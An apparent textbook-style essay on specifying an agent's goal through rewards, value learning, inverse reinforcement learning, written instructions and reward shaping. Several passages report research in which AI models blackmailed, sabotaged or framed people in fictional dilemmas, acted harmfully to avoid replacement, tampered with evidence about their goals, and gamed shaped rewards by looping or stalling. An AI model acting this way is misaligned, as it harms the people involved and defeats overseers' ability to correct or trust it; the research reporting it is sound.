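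The lever agent has two candidate utility functions, one that counts green lamps and one that counts red. Suppose the designer holds up a card before the first pull, and the card shows the colour the designer wants nine times out of ten. If the card is green, P(U | h) should be 0.9 for the function that counts green lamps. A left pull is then worth 0.82, so the agent pulls left.

Suppose an engineer enters the rule backwards, so that a green card gives a probability of 0.9 to red. The agent sees the same card, has the same candidates and makes the same predictions about the lamps, but it pulls right. If the designer shouts at it, the agent will hear the shouting and may have predicted it, but it won't treat the shouting as evidence about its goal unless P(U | h) links the two.

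The designers of a value learner therefore hardwire the rule that connects evidence to utility. Dewey acknowledges that the design can learn any utility function only if its designers supply an idea of what counts as evidence about it. The inner sum gives a single number for each history, so we could call it u(h) and describe the value learner as an agent with a fixed utility function over histories. The practical advantage is that a designer may find it easier to describe good evidence about a goal than to describe the goal.

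The design fails if that description is wrong or if the list of candidate goals omits the true one. If the designer wants the lamps to alternate, an agent that considers only "more green" and "more red" will never learn this. Because h includes future percepts, an agent that can influence the evidence may do so. For example, if green were easier to light than red, the lever agent would prefer to be shown a green card. Everitt and Hutter point out that agents that learn from human behaviour can have a similar incentive to tamper with what they observe.

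Everitt and Hutter's own design uses the reward signal as evidence about the true goal. In their comparison, the designer has to specify a utility function for a utility maximiser, the rule P(U | observation) for a value learner, and nothing for a reward maximiser. This understates what a reward maximiser needs, because its equation already contains the instruction to add up r, and somebody still has to judge the outcomes while the agent runs.

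### People's choices as evidence

Inverse reinforcement learning uses what people do as evidence about what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) turned this into a game for a human and a robot. Both receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what it depends on. The robot therefore has a reason to watch the human closely, and the human has a reason to choose informative actions, even if another action would give a higher immediate payoff. Researchers now call such games assistance games.

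On the lever machine, the designer could make the first pull and leave the other nine to the agent. Suppose the agent assumes people choose the lever that suits them 95% of the time. If it sees the designer pull left, it becomes 95% sure that the designer wants green. A left pull is then worth 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. The agent has learned the goal without a reward channel, but only by relying on its assumption about how people choose.

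Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't supply the assumption. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy. Suppose an operator always pulls left. The operator might:

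- want green and understand the machine;
- want red and believe that somebody has swapped the bulbs;
- want red and reliably choose the worst lever for getting it;
- want nothing from the lamps and pull left out of habit.

All four explanations predict the same pulls. More generally, any reward function fits the behaviour perfectly when combined with a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward function it receives, so the behaviour rules out no reward function. Watching for longer doesn't help, because this is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Richens and colleagues could recover an agent's model from its policy only because they knew the agent's goals and assumed it was good at achieving them.

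This ignorance can lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, which shows that for every policy there is some reward function under which the agent's loss is at least half the largest possible loss. On the lever machine, the best policy lights nine lamps of the wanted colour on average and the worst lights one, so the largest loss is eight lamps. An agent that tosses a coin before each pull loses four lamps, whichever colour the designer wants, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

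When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't solve the problem if simplicity means the length of the shortest program that describes the explanation. A program that contains the true planner and reward function needs only a few extra instructions to compute the person's policy, and a few more to turn that policy into a goal, as in the earlier proof that every policy is optimal for some utility function. The person then appears perfectly rational, with the sole aim of behaving exactly as they do. This explanation is absurd, but its program is at most slightly longer than the true one. It also takes only a few instructions to reverse both the reward function and the planner, so that someone who wants green and chooses well is described as wanting red and choosing badly.

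They also argue, as a conjecture, that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because a realistic planner has to specify the size of every bias. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The proofs depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is extremely short. But the inventor would have to know that explanation already.

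One objection is that people work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a fairly small set will let an agent infer the rest from data.

Small errors in assumptions about how people choose can matter a lot. Many methods assume that people choose well apart from random slips. Suppose a designer wants green but wrongly believes that somebody has swapped the bulbs, and so pulls right three times. An agent that expects people to choose correctly 95% of the time, independently on each pull, multiplies its odds on red by 19 each time. Starting from even odds, it ends up about 7,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong colour.

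### Instructions in words

When Legg and Hutter rejected language as a way to give an agent its goal in 2006, few artificial agents could understand an ordinary sentence. Language models now follow written instructions, so a designer can often state the goal by typing "light the green lamp".

Understanding an instruction isn't enough to make a model follow it, though. A model that has only learned to continue text might treat the instruction as a line from a manual and write the next line. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of instructions and good responses, and by rewarding responses that people or other models rate highly. If the examples always showed the assistant doing the opposite of what the user asked, the model could understand English just as well, but it would pull the right-hand lever when told to "light the green lamp".

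Hutter describes something similar for AIXI, which starts with no language. It can learn to listen to an informative teacher because doing so increases its reward. The teacher can then use words to direct it to new goals, but only because AIXI already pursued reward.

Anthropic has written a long description of the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, called *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The document says that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes how Claude behaves. A text like this can describe goals that nobody could write as a formula, but Anthropic still has to get the model to act on it.

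*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of teaching a model how to behave. The tests used fictional dilemmas in which an AI could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

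A much smaller set of examples worked just as well, even though in these the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to match the relevant section of the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases. The constitution improved the model's behaviour here through the examples that developers used it to produce.

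They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. With a large, carefully made set, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. They warn that a model might memorise the constitution well enough to predict every sentence and still not act on it.

The effect of the words can also depend on the setting. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats in which the assistant had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why the models misbehaved when they could act through tools. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

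Written explanations can help with the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, that the same behaviour fits many goals. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model on different documents. The first copy's documents attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations that expressed those preferences, such as choosing cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The conversations fitted both values, and the documents determined which one each copy learned.

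Models trained only on the documents adopted the values less strongly than models also trained on the cheese conversations. In a more realistic test, a model working as a company's email agent could do harm to avoid being replaced. Combining the two kinds of training reduced one model's misbehaviour from 68% to 5%, much more than either did alone.

Instructions in words also leave room for interpretation. Li and colleagues trained models on a list of rules without explanations, and some of the models reinterpreted the rules to justify harmful actions. In one model, adding explanations of the values behind the rules reduced how often this happened from 20% to 2%.

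### What has to be fixed beforehand

All these methods need something the agent receives to bear on its goal. In Dewey's formula, this means that P(U | h) must differ between some histories. If it is the same for every history, the lever agent will do no better than its average of five lamps, however many cards, words or numbers its designer sends.

To do better, the agent needs P(U | h) to change with at least some percepts. It can learn some of the connections between percepts and the goal. For example, if reward follows whenever it lights the colour named on a screen, it might come to treat the screen as evidence about the goal. But it can learn this only because it already treats reward as evidence about the goal. If it had learned to do that from some other input, it would already have had to treat that input as evidence. The agent's design or training procedure must therefore supply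 at least one connection that the agent did not learn from its percepts.

Inputs other than reward can also convey the goal to the agent. A designer could give the lever agent a switch with one position for green and another for red. A switch is as simple as a reward, and it indicates the goal colour before the first pull. But the designer must know when building the agent that the goal will be one of those two colours. A designer could instead specify a preferred probability distribution over observations, but the designer would then have to decide in advance what the agent should observe.

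With a reward signal, the agent doesn't need a list of goals, a theory of human mistakes or a vocabulary. It only has to add numbers and prefer larger totals, and it can pursue a goal that nobody had thought of when it was built, as long as somebody can score the results. So Legg and Hutter's argument supports the claim that an agent with an unknown goal needs some input whose relation to utility is fixed beforehand, and that a reward signal is the simplest such input that leaves the goal open. It doesn't show that every such agent needs a reward.

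## Choosing between reward at the end and reward along the way

A designer who can score an agent's results still has to choose between one reward at the end and smaller rewards at each step. Step rewards give the agent something to learn from during the episode (see the next section). They can also change the goal, even for an agent that knows the whole reward function and has nothing left to learn.

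A terminal reward avoids this problem. If the designer scores each episode when it ends and gives the agent that score as its reward, the agent's return is the score.

### Splitting a score into steps

A designer can always split the score of a finite episode into step rewards. The method is to keep a running score, which gives every unfinished history a number too, and to pay the change in it after each step. If u₀ is the score at the start and uₙ the score of the finished episode, the rewards add up to

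(u₁ − u₀) + (u₂ − u₁) + … + (uₙ − uₙ₋₁) = uₙ − u₀.

Everything in the middle cancels. The starting score u₀ is the same whatever the agent does, so maximising the sum means maximising uₙ.

The scores before the final one can therefore be anything. Suppose the running score in a chess game is the number of pieces the program has captured, until the final move replaces it with 1 for a win or 0 for any other result. A program that captures nine pieces and loses gets nine rewards of 1 and then a reward of −9. One that captures two pieces and wins gets two rewards of 1 and then −1. The returns are 0 for the loss and 1 for the win, as they should be. Sutton and Barto's warning against rewarding captures applies when the program keeps those rewards after losing.

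*Utility versus Reward function* describes a version in which the running score is the utility the agent could expect if it followed some fixed policy from then on. It also shows why the episode has to end. Suppose an agent that never stops has a utility of 1 if it always pulls left and 0 if it ever pulls right. If the fixed policy is to pull right, the running score and every reward are always 0, even if the agent always pulls left, because there is no last step at which the true score replaces the running one.

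Splitting a score this way may require whoever computes the rewards to remember the complete history, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Most reinforcement learning methods assume a *memoryless* (or Markov) reward, which depends only on the latest step, but only some goals can be expressed that way.

### From preferences to sums

To find out which goals these are, we can start from the designer's preferences over gambles, such as a 70% chance of one history and a 30% chance of another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that four conditions on such preferences are enough to produce a utility function:

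- Completeness: the designer can compare any two gambles, and may be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The better gamble is then always the one with the higher expected utility. These conditions apply to the designer's goal, not to how competently the agent pursues it. Bowling and colleagues make the same point about people, whose behaviour often breaks the conditions even when their goals satisfy them.

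So far, utility applies only to whole histories and is not divided into parts. The next assumption is that past events don't affect how the designer ranks the possible ways of continuing. After three pulls of a lever, for example, the ranking is the same whichever lamps have lit.

Let x be a step and "rest" whatever follows it. The utility of "x, then rest" must rank all gambles over the rest exactly as the utility of the rest alone does. Two utility functions that rank every gamble the same way can differ only in their zero point and their unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. So

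u(x, then rest) = r(x) + m(x) × u(rest),

where r(x) is any number and m(x) is positive. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, prove this, and also prove the converse, that any utility of this form ignores the past in the required sense. The number r(x) looks like a reward, but m(x) multiplies everything that comes later.

Suppose each green lamp is worth 1, but every red lamp halves the value of all the lamps after it. Then green has r = 1 and m = 1, while red has r = 0 and m = ½. Green followed by red is worth 1, and red followed by green is worth ½. If we gave each colour a fixed reward and added the rewards, both orders would have the same total.

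Adding rewards therefore requires a further assumption, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call additivity. It sets m(x) to 1 for every step, so a better continuation adds the same amount of value whatever came before it. This is often reasonable and makes the mathematics much easier, but a designer with perfectly consistent preferences can reject it. Ordinary discounting also violates it, since it sets m to the same number below 1 at every step. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives conditions under which utility has a step-by-step form even though it depends on the full history.

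### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling and colleagues set out to determine exactly when this reward hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a preference over gambles on histories and let each step have its own discount γ, between 0 and 1.

Their answer adds a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, to the four above. Suppose a step x can be followed by either of two continuations, A and B. One gamble gives "x, then A" with probability 1/(1 + γ) and B otherwise. The other gives "x, then B" with probability 1/(1 + γ) and A otherwise. The designer must be indifferent between the two gambles, for some γ that depends only on x. When γ is 1, the probabilities are even, and the condition means that the designer doesn't care whether x delays A or B.

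Bowling and colleagues prove that a memoryless reward with such discounts can represent a goal if and only if the goal satisfies all five conditions. The formula is the one above with γ(x) in place of m(x). When γ is 0, nothing after the step counts, so a γ of 0 can mark the end of an episode.

Some simple goals can't be expressed with a memoryless reward. Suppose the designer wants two pulls to light different colours. If the first lamp is green, red must earn more than green on the second pull, and if the first is red, green must earn more than red. A memoryless reward for the second pull depends only on the second lamp, so it can't meet both requirements. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks the rewards for both colours by the same factor. A separate reward rule for each pull doesn't help either, because both requirements concern the second pull. Bowling and colleagues trace the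 failure to their fifth condition.

The reward for this goal is easy to fix. If the box that gives the reward also records the first lamp, it can give 1 when the second lamp differs and 0 otherwise. A terminal reward also works, because whoever computes it can look at both lamps.

An agent can also need memory when its goal penalises risk. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between a further 0 and 1. Suppose the first 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the designer values the average total minus c times its variance. Always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, so the variance is zero. The second policy is better when c is above 2, but the agent can't follow it unless it remembers the first number.

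Other failures are harder to fix. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible per trip while arriving no more than five minutes late on average. Route A is punctual and earns $10. Route B is eight minutes late and earns $20. Route A is better because B breaks the limit. Now suppose the taxi takes another punctual $10 route on half its trips. If it takes B on the other half, it averages four minutes late and $15 per trip, which is within the limit. If it takes A instead, it averages only $10, so B is now better. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a more abstract example of the same kind.

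A designer may also be unable to compare two outcomes at all. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to rule out goals with incomparable outcomes. Delaying the reward wouldn't help with either problem, since the designer has no single score to give.

Exceptions like these are common. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that a single memoryless reward can't express most tasks in each of three classes: tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. Designers can sometimes check their own case, because *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) provides efficient algorithms that decide whether such a reward can express a given task and construct one if it can.

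### When a bonus changes the goal

Designers often start with a terminal reward and add step rewards to it. Suppose an agent gets 1 for finishing a task and 0.05 for every step, perhaps to encourage it to keep going. The episode stops after 100 steps. If the agent finishes at step 10, it earns 1 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.5. If it stalls until the limit, it earns 100 × 0.05 = 5.

An agent that understands this reward function won't finish at step 10. If it can time its actions precisely, it will wait until step 100 to finish, for a total reward of 6.

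| Reward per step | Finish at step 10 | Finish at step 100 | Never finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 6 | 5 |
| −0.05 | 0.5 | −4 | −5 |

A smaller bonus makes the problem less obvious. With a bonus of 0.01 per step, the agent gets more reward by finishing at step 10 than by never finishing, but it still gets more the longer it delays finishing.

A penalty of 0.05 a step removes the reason to delay, but it can also make failing early worth more than finishing. Suppose the agent can end the episode in failure on its first step, for a total of −0.05. Finishing at step n earns 1 − 0.05n, which is lower than −0.05 when n is more than 21, so if the task takes 30 steps, the best policy is to fail immediately.

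Discounting changes these comparisons too. If each step's weight is 0.9 times the previous one's, then with the bonus of 0.05, finishing at step 10 is worth about 0.71 and stalling is worth 0.50, so the agent should finish as soon as it can. But a designer who uses this discount to prevent stalling also makes distant goals almost worthless, since a reward of 1 at step 50 is worth less than 0.006 at the start.

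The trouble arises when the agent can control how long an episode lasts. On the lever machine, every episode lasts ten pulls, so a bonus of 0.05 per pull adds 0.5 to every return and does not change how the returns rank.

Bonuses for progress can lead to the wrong behaviour even when the agent can't gain by waiting. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

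*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows that a bonus for progress can lead an agent to repeat a loop instead of reaching the goal. Suppose each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1. Going forward and back then earns 1 point, and the agent can repeat it indefinitely. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each move back, the round trip loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

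### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general method, potential-based shaping. *Shaping* means adding rewards to guide an agent. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be a rough estimate of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its usual reward plus

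γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is now the ordinary discount factor, the same at every step. If there is no discounting, this is just the rise or fall in potential.

The proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged uses the same cancellation as the running score. Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The shaping reward at step t has a weight of γᵗ, so it contributes γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ). The next step subtracts exactly the γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) that this step added. After all the cancellations, only the two ends remain:

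shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent can't affect Φ(s₀), because it hasn't acted yet. If the potential is zero wherever the episode ends, the other term disappears. Every policy's expected return from a given starting state then changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This is true even when outcomes are random, because the equation holds for every possible history.

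If the final potential isn't zero, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) can reward the agent for ending in the wrong state. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the agent starts from a potential of 0 and there is no discounting, its total reward with shaping is 1,000 for ending in the first state and 110 for ending in the second. Setting both final potentials to zero returns the totals to 0 and 100.

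Grześ had suggested leaving out the shaping reward on the last step. This doesn't work, because the sum of the shaping rewards then depends on the potential of the second-to-last state, which the agent can also influence.

We can now replace the bonus of 0.05 a step with one that doesn't cause stalling. Suppose the task has ten stages, finishing earns 1, and there is no discounting. Let the potential be 0.1 times the number of completed stages, and zero when the episode ends. The agent receives 0.1 for each of the first nine stages. For the last stage, it receives the terminal reward of 1 minus the accumulated potential of 0.9, which is also 0.1. The designer has split the terminal reward into ten equal parts. An agent that completes nine stages and then stalls receives 0.9 but loses it at the time limit, for a total of 0.

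Ng and colleagues also showed that only shaping of this form carries a guarantee without further assumptions about the environment. Other bonuses can be harmless in a particular environment, as the fixed bonus is on the lever machine. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the result to designers who have certain kinds of partial knowledge about how the environment works.

The guarantee is about which policy is best and doesn't cover how quickly an agent finds it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid robot learning to run, found that potential-based rewards barely sped up learning compared with ordinary bonuses. But they were much less sensitive to the size of the bonus, which could save a designer a lot of trial and error.

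### What the end of an episode is worth

When an episode ends, the agent receives no more rewards, so its total is the same as if it received zero at every later step. The agent therefore compares every other possible future with an ending worth zero, even though the designer may never have chosen that value.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) treats a break in the history of AIXI or a related agent as the agent's death. It proves that an agent that maximises expected reward behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with zero reward.

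The sign of the rewards can therefore determine whether the agent tries to survive. Martin and colleagues consider an agent that knows its environment and always has some action with a non-zero value. If no reward is negative, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Changing the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] thus makes death the best outcome instead of the worst.

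A shift in the rewards can matter even if none of them becomes negative. In the example from Wyeth and Hutter in the previous section, the safe policy gives a reward of 1 per step and has a value of 1. The risky policy gives 2 but may end the history first, so its value is only 2/3, a third of its reward.

Subtracting 0.6 from both rewards leaves 0.4 and 1.4. The safe policy is then worth 0.4, and the risky one 1.4/3, or about 0.47. The risky policy is now better, although both rewards are still positive. Surviving is now worth less, while the value of ending is still zero.

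A designer can add 10 to the utility of every complete history without changing any choice. Adding 10 to the reward at every step can change choices, because longer histories gain more. Bowling and colleagues' theorem accordingly lets a designer multiply all the rewards by a positive number but not add a constant to them. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same conclusion from shaping. With discounting, a constant bonus c is equivalent to giving every state a potential of c/(γ − 1). This doesn't change the agent's choices if it never stops. If it can stop, the final potential has to be zero, and a constant bonus breaks that rule.

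The designer can set the value of each kind of ending by giving it an explicit terminal reward, such as 1 for finishing, 0 for running out of time and −10 for a crash. Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would shut itself down once it became capable enough to do so. They acknowledge that such an agent would pose its own risks, since the designer would have to give it a safe way to stop.

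Even a well-chosen value has no effect if the agent doesn't expect the ending. AIXI can't learn from its own death, and each time it survives a danger, it becomes more confident that there was none. Suppose it takes the risky action ten times and survives. The probability of this is 1/1,024 if each attempt had a ½ chance of killing it, and 1 if the action is safe. The evidence favours safety by about a thousand to one, and it will always favour safety, because the agent never observes its own death. Training over many episodes helps, because the training procedure can record how earlier episodes ended.

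### True ends and time limits

A simulation that stops after 1,000 steps so that the computer can start another may not have reached a true end, unlike a robot that falls off a table. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes tasks where the time limit is part of the goal from tasks where it is only a convenience for training.

If the time limit is part of the goal, the agent needs to know how much time is left. In one example, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of -1 at every later step. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent without a clock can't tell when the last step has come, so its best policy is never to jump.

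If the time limit is only a convenience, stopping the sum of rewards there teaches the agent the wrong goal. A simulated one-legged robot that could see the remaining time learned to hop forward efficiently, then throw itself forward as time ran out. This covers the most distance in the time allowed, but it's a bad strategy if the robot is meant to keep moving.

The remedy is to add an estimate of what the agent would have earned after the cut-off. Many learning methods already estimate the future value v(s′) of the state the agent reaches. After receiving a reward r, they use the target

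- r, if the episode has truly ended;
- r + γv(s′), if it continues or if only the clock has stopped it.

With this change, the robot trained on episodes of 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

If the sum of rewards stops at the time limit, the potential there must be zero, as at any other end of an episode. If the agent instead adds an estimate of future value at the limit, the potential should keep its usual value. Shaping lowers each state's future value by exactly its potential, which cancels the potential added by the last shaping reward.

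A bad bonus can make an agent stall even when the agent treats the time limit correctly. Suppose the agent that earns 0.05 a step discounts future reward by a factor of 0.99 per step and counts the future beyond the limit. Stalling forever is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, while finishing at step 10 is worth about 1.4. Pardo and colleagues saw something similar in one of their simulated robots, which learned to stay in place and collect a bonus for staying alive.

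### A guide to choosing

If the goal is a running total, such as the number of cans a robot collects, the designer can reward the agent for each item. If the goal is a result, such as winning a game or finishing a repair, it's safer to start with a reward at the end and add intermediate rewards only if they are derived from a potential function. When the value of a step depends on earlier steps, the reward function needs a record of them.

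The designer also has to decide how much reward to give for each kind of ending, and whether the time limit is part of the task. It's then worth calculating by hand the return of a few bad policies, including doing nothing until the time limit, repeating a move that earns reward, and ending the episode as soon as possible. If any of them has a higher return than doing the task properly, the reward function is wrong.

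Some mistakes only become visible once the agent starts acting:

| What the agent does | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Goes round in loops | It earns a bonus for progress and loses less when it goes back | Pay the change in a potential |
| Stalls, or finishes as late as possible | It earns a positive reward for each step | Remove the bonus, or use a potential that is zero at every end |
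| Ends the episode early | Each step costs more than failing does | Reduce the cost per step, or penalise failure |
| Takes reckless risks just before the time limit | The sum stops at a limit that isn't part of the task | Count the estimated value beyond the limit |

An agent can also stall or go in circles because it hasn't yet learned how to finish the task. To tell whether the reward function is at fault, the designer can compare the return from the agent's current behaviour with the return from doing the task properly. If the current behaviour earns more, further training will only make the agent better at the wrong thing. If it earns less, the reward function may be fine and the agent may need more experience or earlier feedback.

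## Using rewards received during an episode to learn

A terminal reward can only help in later episodes, while an in-episode reward can also change what the agent does next.

Suppose the lever agent sees the lamp and the reward after each pull, and knows that the wanted colour earns 1 and the other colour 0. Its first pull is a guess and earns 0.5 on average. Whatever happens, the result reveals the designer's colour. A green lamp with a reward of 1 means green, and a green lamp with a reward of 0 means red. The agent can then use the better lever for the other nine pulls, so it earns an average of

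0.5 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.6.

If the designer instead adds up the same rewards and delivers them as one score after the tenth pull, the agent earns an average of 5.0, whatever it does. An agent that finds out the colour after k pulls earns an average of 0.5k + 0.9(10 − k) = 9 − 0.4k, so each pull of delay lowers this average by 0.4.

Seeing which lamp lights also helps the agent. If the lamps are hidden and a left pull earns 1, there is still a 10% chance that the designer wants red and the left lever happened to light the red lamp. Later rewards usually correct a wrong guess, and the best policy earns about 8.4. If the lamps are visible but the rewards are hidden, the agent again earns 5.0.

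### The second episode

A score at the end can still be useful if the designer wants the same colour in the next episode and the agent remembers the first episode. If eight lamps were green and the score was 8, the designer must want green, and the agent can earn about 9 in the second.

The agent learns nothing from the score if exactly five lamps of each colour lit up. This happens in about 0.15% of episodes if the agent always pulls left, but in 46% if it pulls each lever five times. Both policies score an average of 5.0 in the first episode. In the second episode, the agent averages almost exactly 9 if it always pulled left in the first, and about 7.2 if it pulled each lever five times. An agent that expects another episode therefore has a reason to always pull left in the first.

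An agent with no memory of earlier episodes can still learn if an update rule changes its parameters after each score. With neither memory nor updates, it will average 5.0 however many scores it receives.

Memory of the first episode is useless if the designer picks a new colour at random for the second. The table gives the average number of lamps of the wanted colour in each case.

| Feedback | First episode | Second episode, same colour | Second episode, new random colour |
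|---|---|---|---|
| A reward after each pull | 8.6 | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| One score at the end | 5.0 | About 9.0 | 5.0 |
| One score at the end, with no memory or updates | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

### Training an agent to learn from reward

When the goal changes from one episode to the next, the agent has to learn the new goal each time. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained agents to do this, an approach known as meta-reinforcement learning. Each agent was a recurrent neural network, which has an internal state that changes with every input. The network's weights determine how the state changes and which action the network chooses.

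In the simplest experiments, the task was to choose between two levers that paid out with unknown probabilities. Training went as follows:

1. The program draws new probabilities for the levers and clears the network's internal state.
2. The network chooses a lever and receives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The reward goes into the network as part of its next input, along with the action it took and the number of the pull.
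4. The same reward also goes to the update rule, which adjusts the weights to increase the total reward.
5. After 100 pulls, the episode ends and a new one begins.

After 20,000 episodes, Wang and colleagues froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new episodes. Within each episode, it still learned which lever was better. Since the weights could no longer change, this learning happened entirely in the network's internal state. The network lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard methods for such problems, but more than the optimal method, which uses Gittins indices.

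When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance, even on their easiest pair of levers, where one paid out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. That task is the lever machine with its lamps hidden.

The update rule and the network use the reward differently. Suppose we train a network on the lever machine and choose the wanted colour at random for each episode. Neither lever earns more on average over training, so the update rule doesn't favour left or right. But it can reinforce a good way of responding to the reward input, such as pulling left after (green, 1) and right after (green, 0). A network that responds in the best way earns 8.6 per episode, even after we freeze its weights.

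If the designer wanted green in every training episode, the network could do even better by ignoring the reward input and always pulling left, which would earn 9.0. But if the designer later wanted red, the frozen network would light only one red lamp per episode on average, despite receiving a reward after every pull. Whether an agent learns from in-episode rewards can therefore depend on whether its training tasks required it to.

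In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) describe this kind of training as two loops. An outer loop changes the weights over many tasks, and an inner loop learns each new task. They explain that the best possible inner loop is Bayesian inference, which combines what was common across the training tasks with evidence from the current one. No theorem guarantees that training will find this solution, but in practice networks often come close.

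Patterns common in training can also mislead the network. Some of Wang and colleagues' networks trained on two levers whose payout probabilities always added to 1, so a payout from one lever was evidence against the other. These networks did worse than others when the two probabilities were unrelated.

### Rewards that are worth more as information

An agent may benefit from choosing a small reward that helps it find a larger one. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the network had 11 levers and five pulls. One of the first ten levers gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount indicated which lever gave 5. For example, 0.2 meant the second lever.

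The eleventh lever pays 0.55 on average, while a random choice among the others pays 1.4. But an agent that starts with the eleventh lever can earn 5 on each of the remaining four pulls, for an average total of 20.55. An agent that instead tries the other levers one by one until it finds the best averages a total of 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh lever once and then went straight to the best one.

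An agent can also have good reason not to repeat an action that just earned a reward. Suppose the lever agent pulls left, the red lamp lights, and it receives a 1. The agent should conclude that the designer wants red, and so pull right, whereas an agent that simply repeated rewarded actions would pull left again. Wang and colleagues tested their network on a similar task, and it switched actions in this way, as if it were using a model of the task. They caution that this behaviour has other possible explanations.

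They also adapted an experiment in which the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys a series of choices between two objects, only one of which hid food. The network chose between two pictures it had never seen. Its first choice was a guess, but from the second trial onwards it always chose the rewarded picture. But training didn't reliably produce this ability. Even with the better of two network designs, only 43% of training runs reached the highest level of performance.

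### How a transformer uses rewards in its input

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can also learn from rewards without changing their weights. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained small transformers on two kinds of maze, a 25-square grid and a branching tree. Each model received a record of a mostly random walk through a maze that listed each move, where it led and any reward. It then had to choose the best move from a given position.

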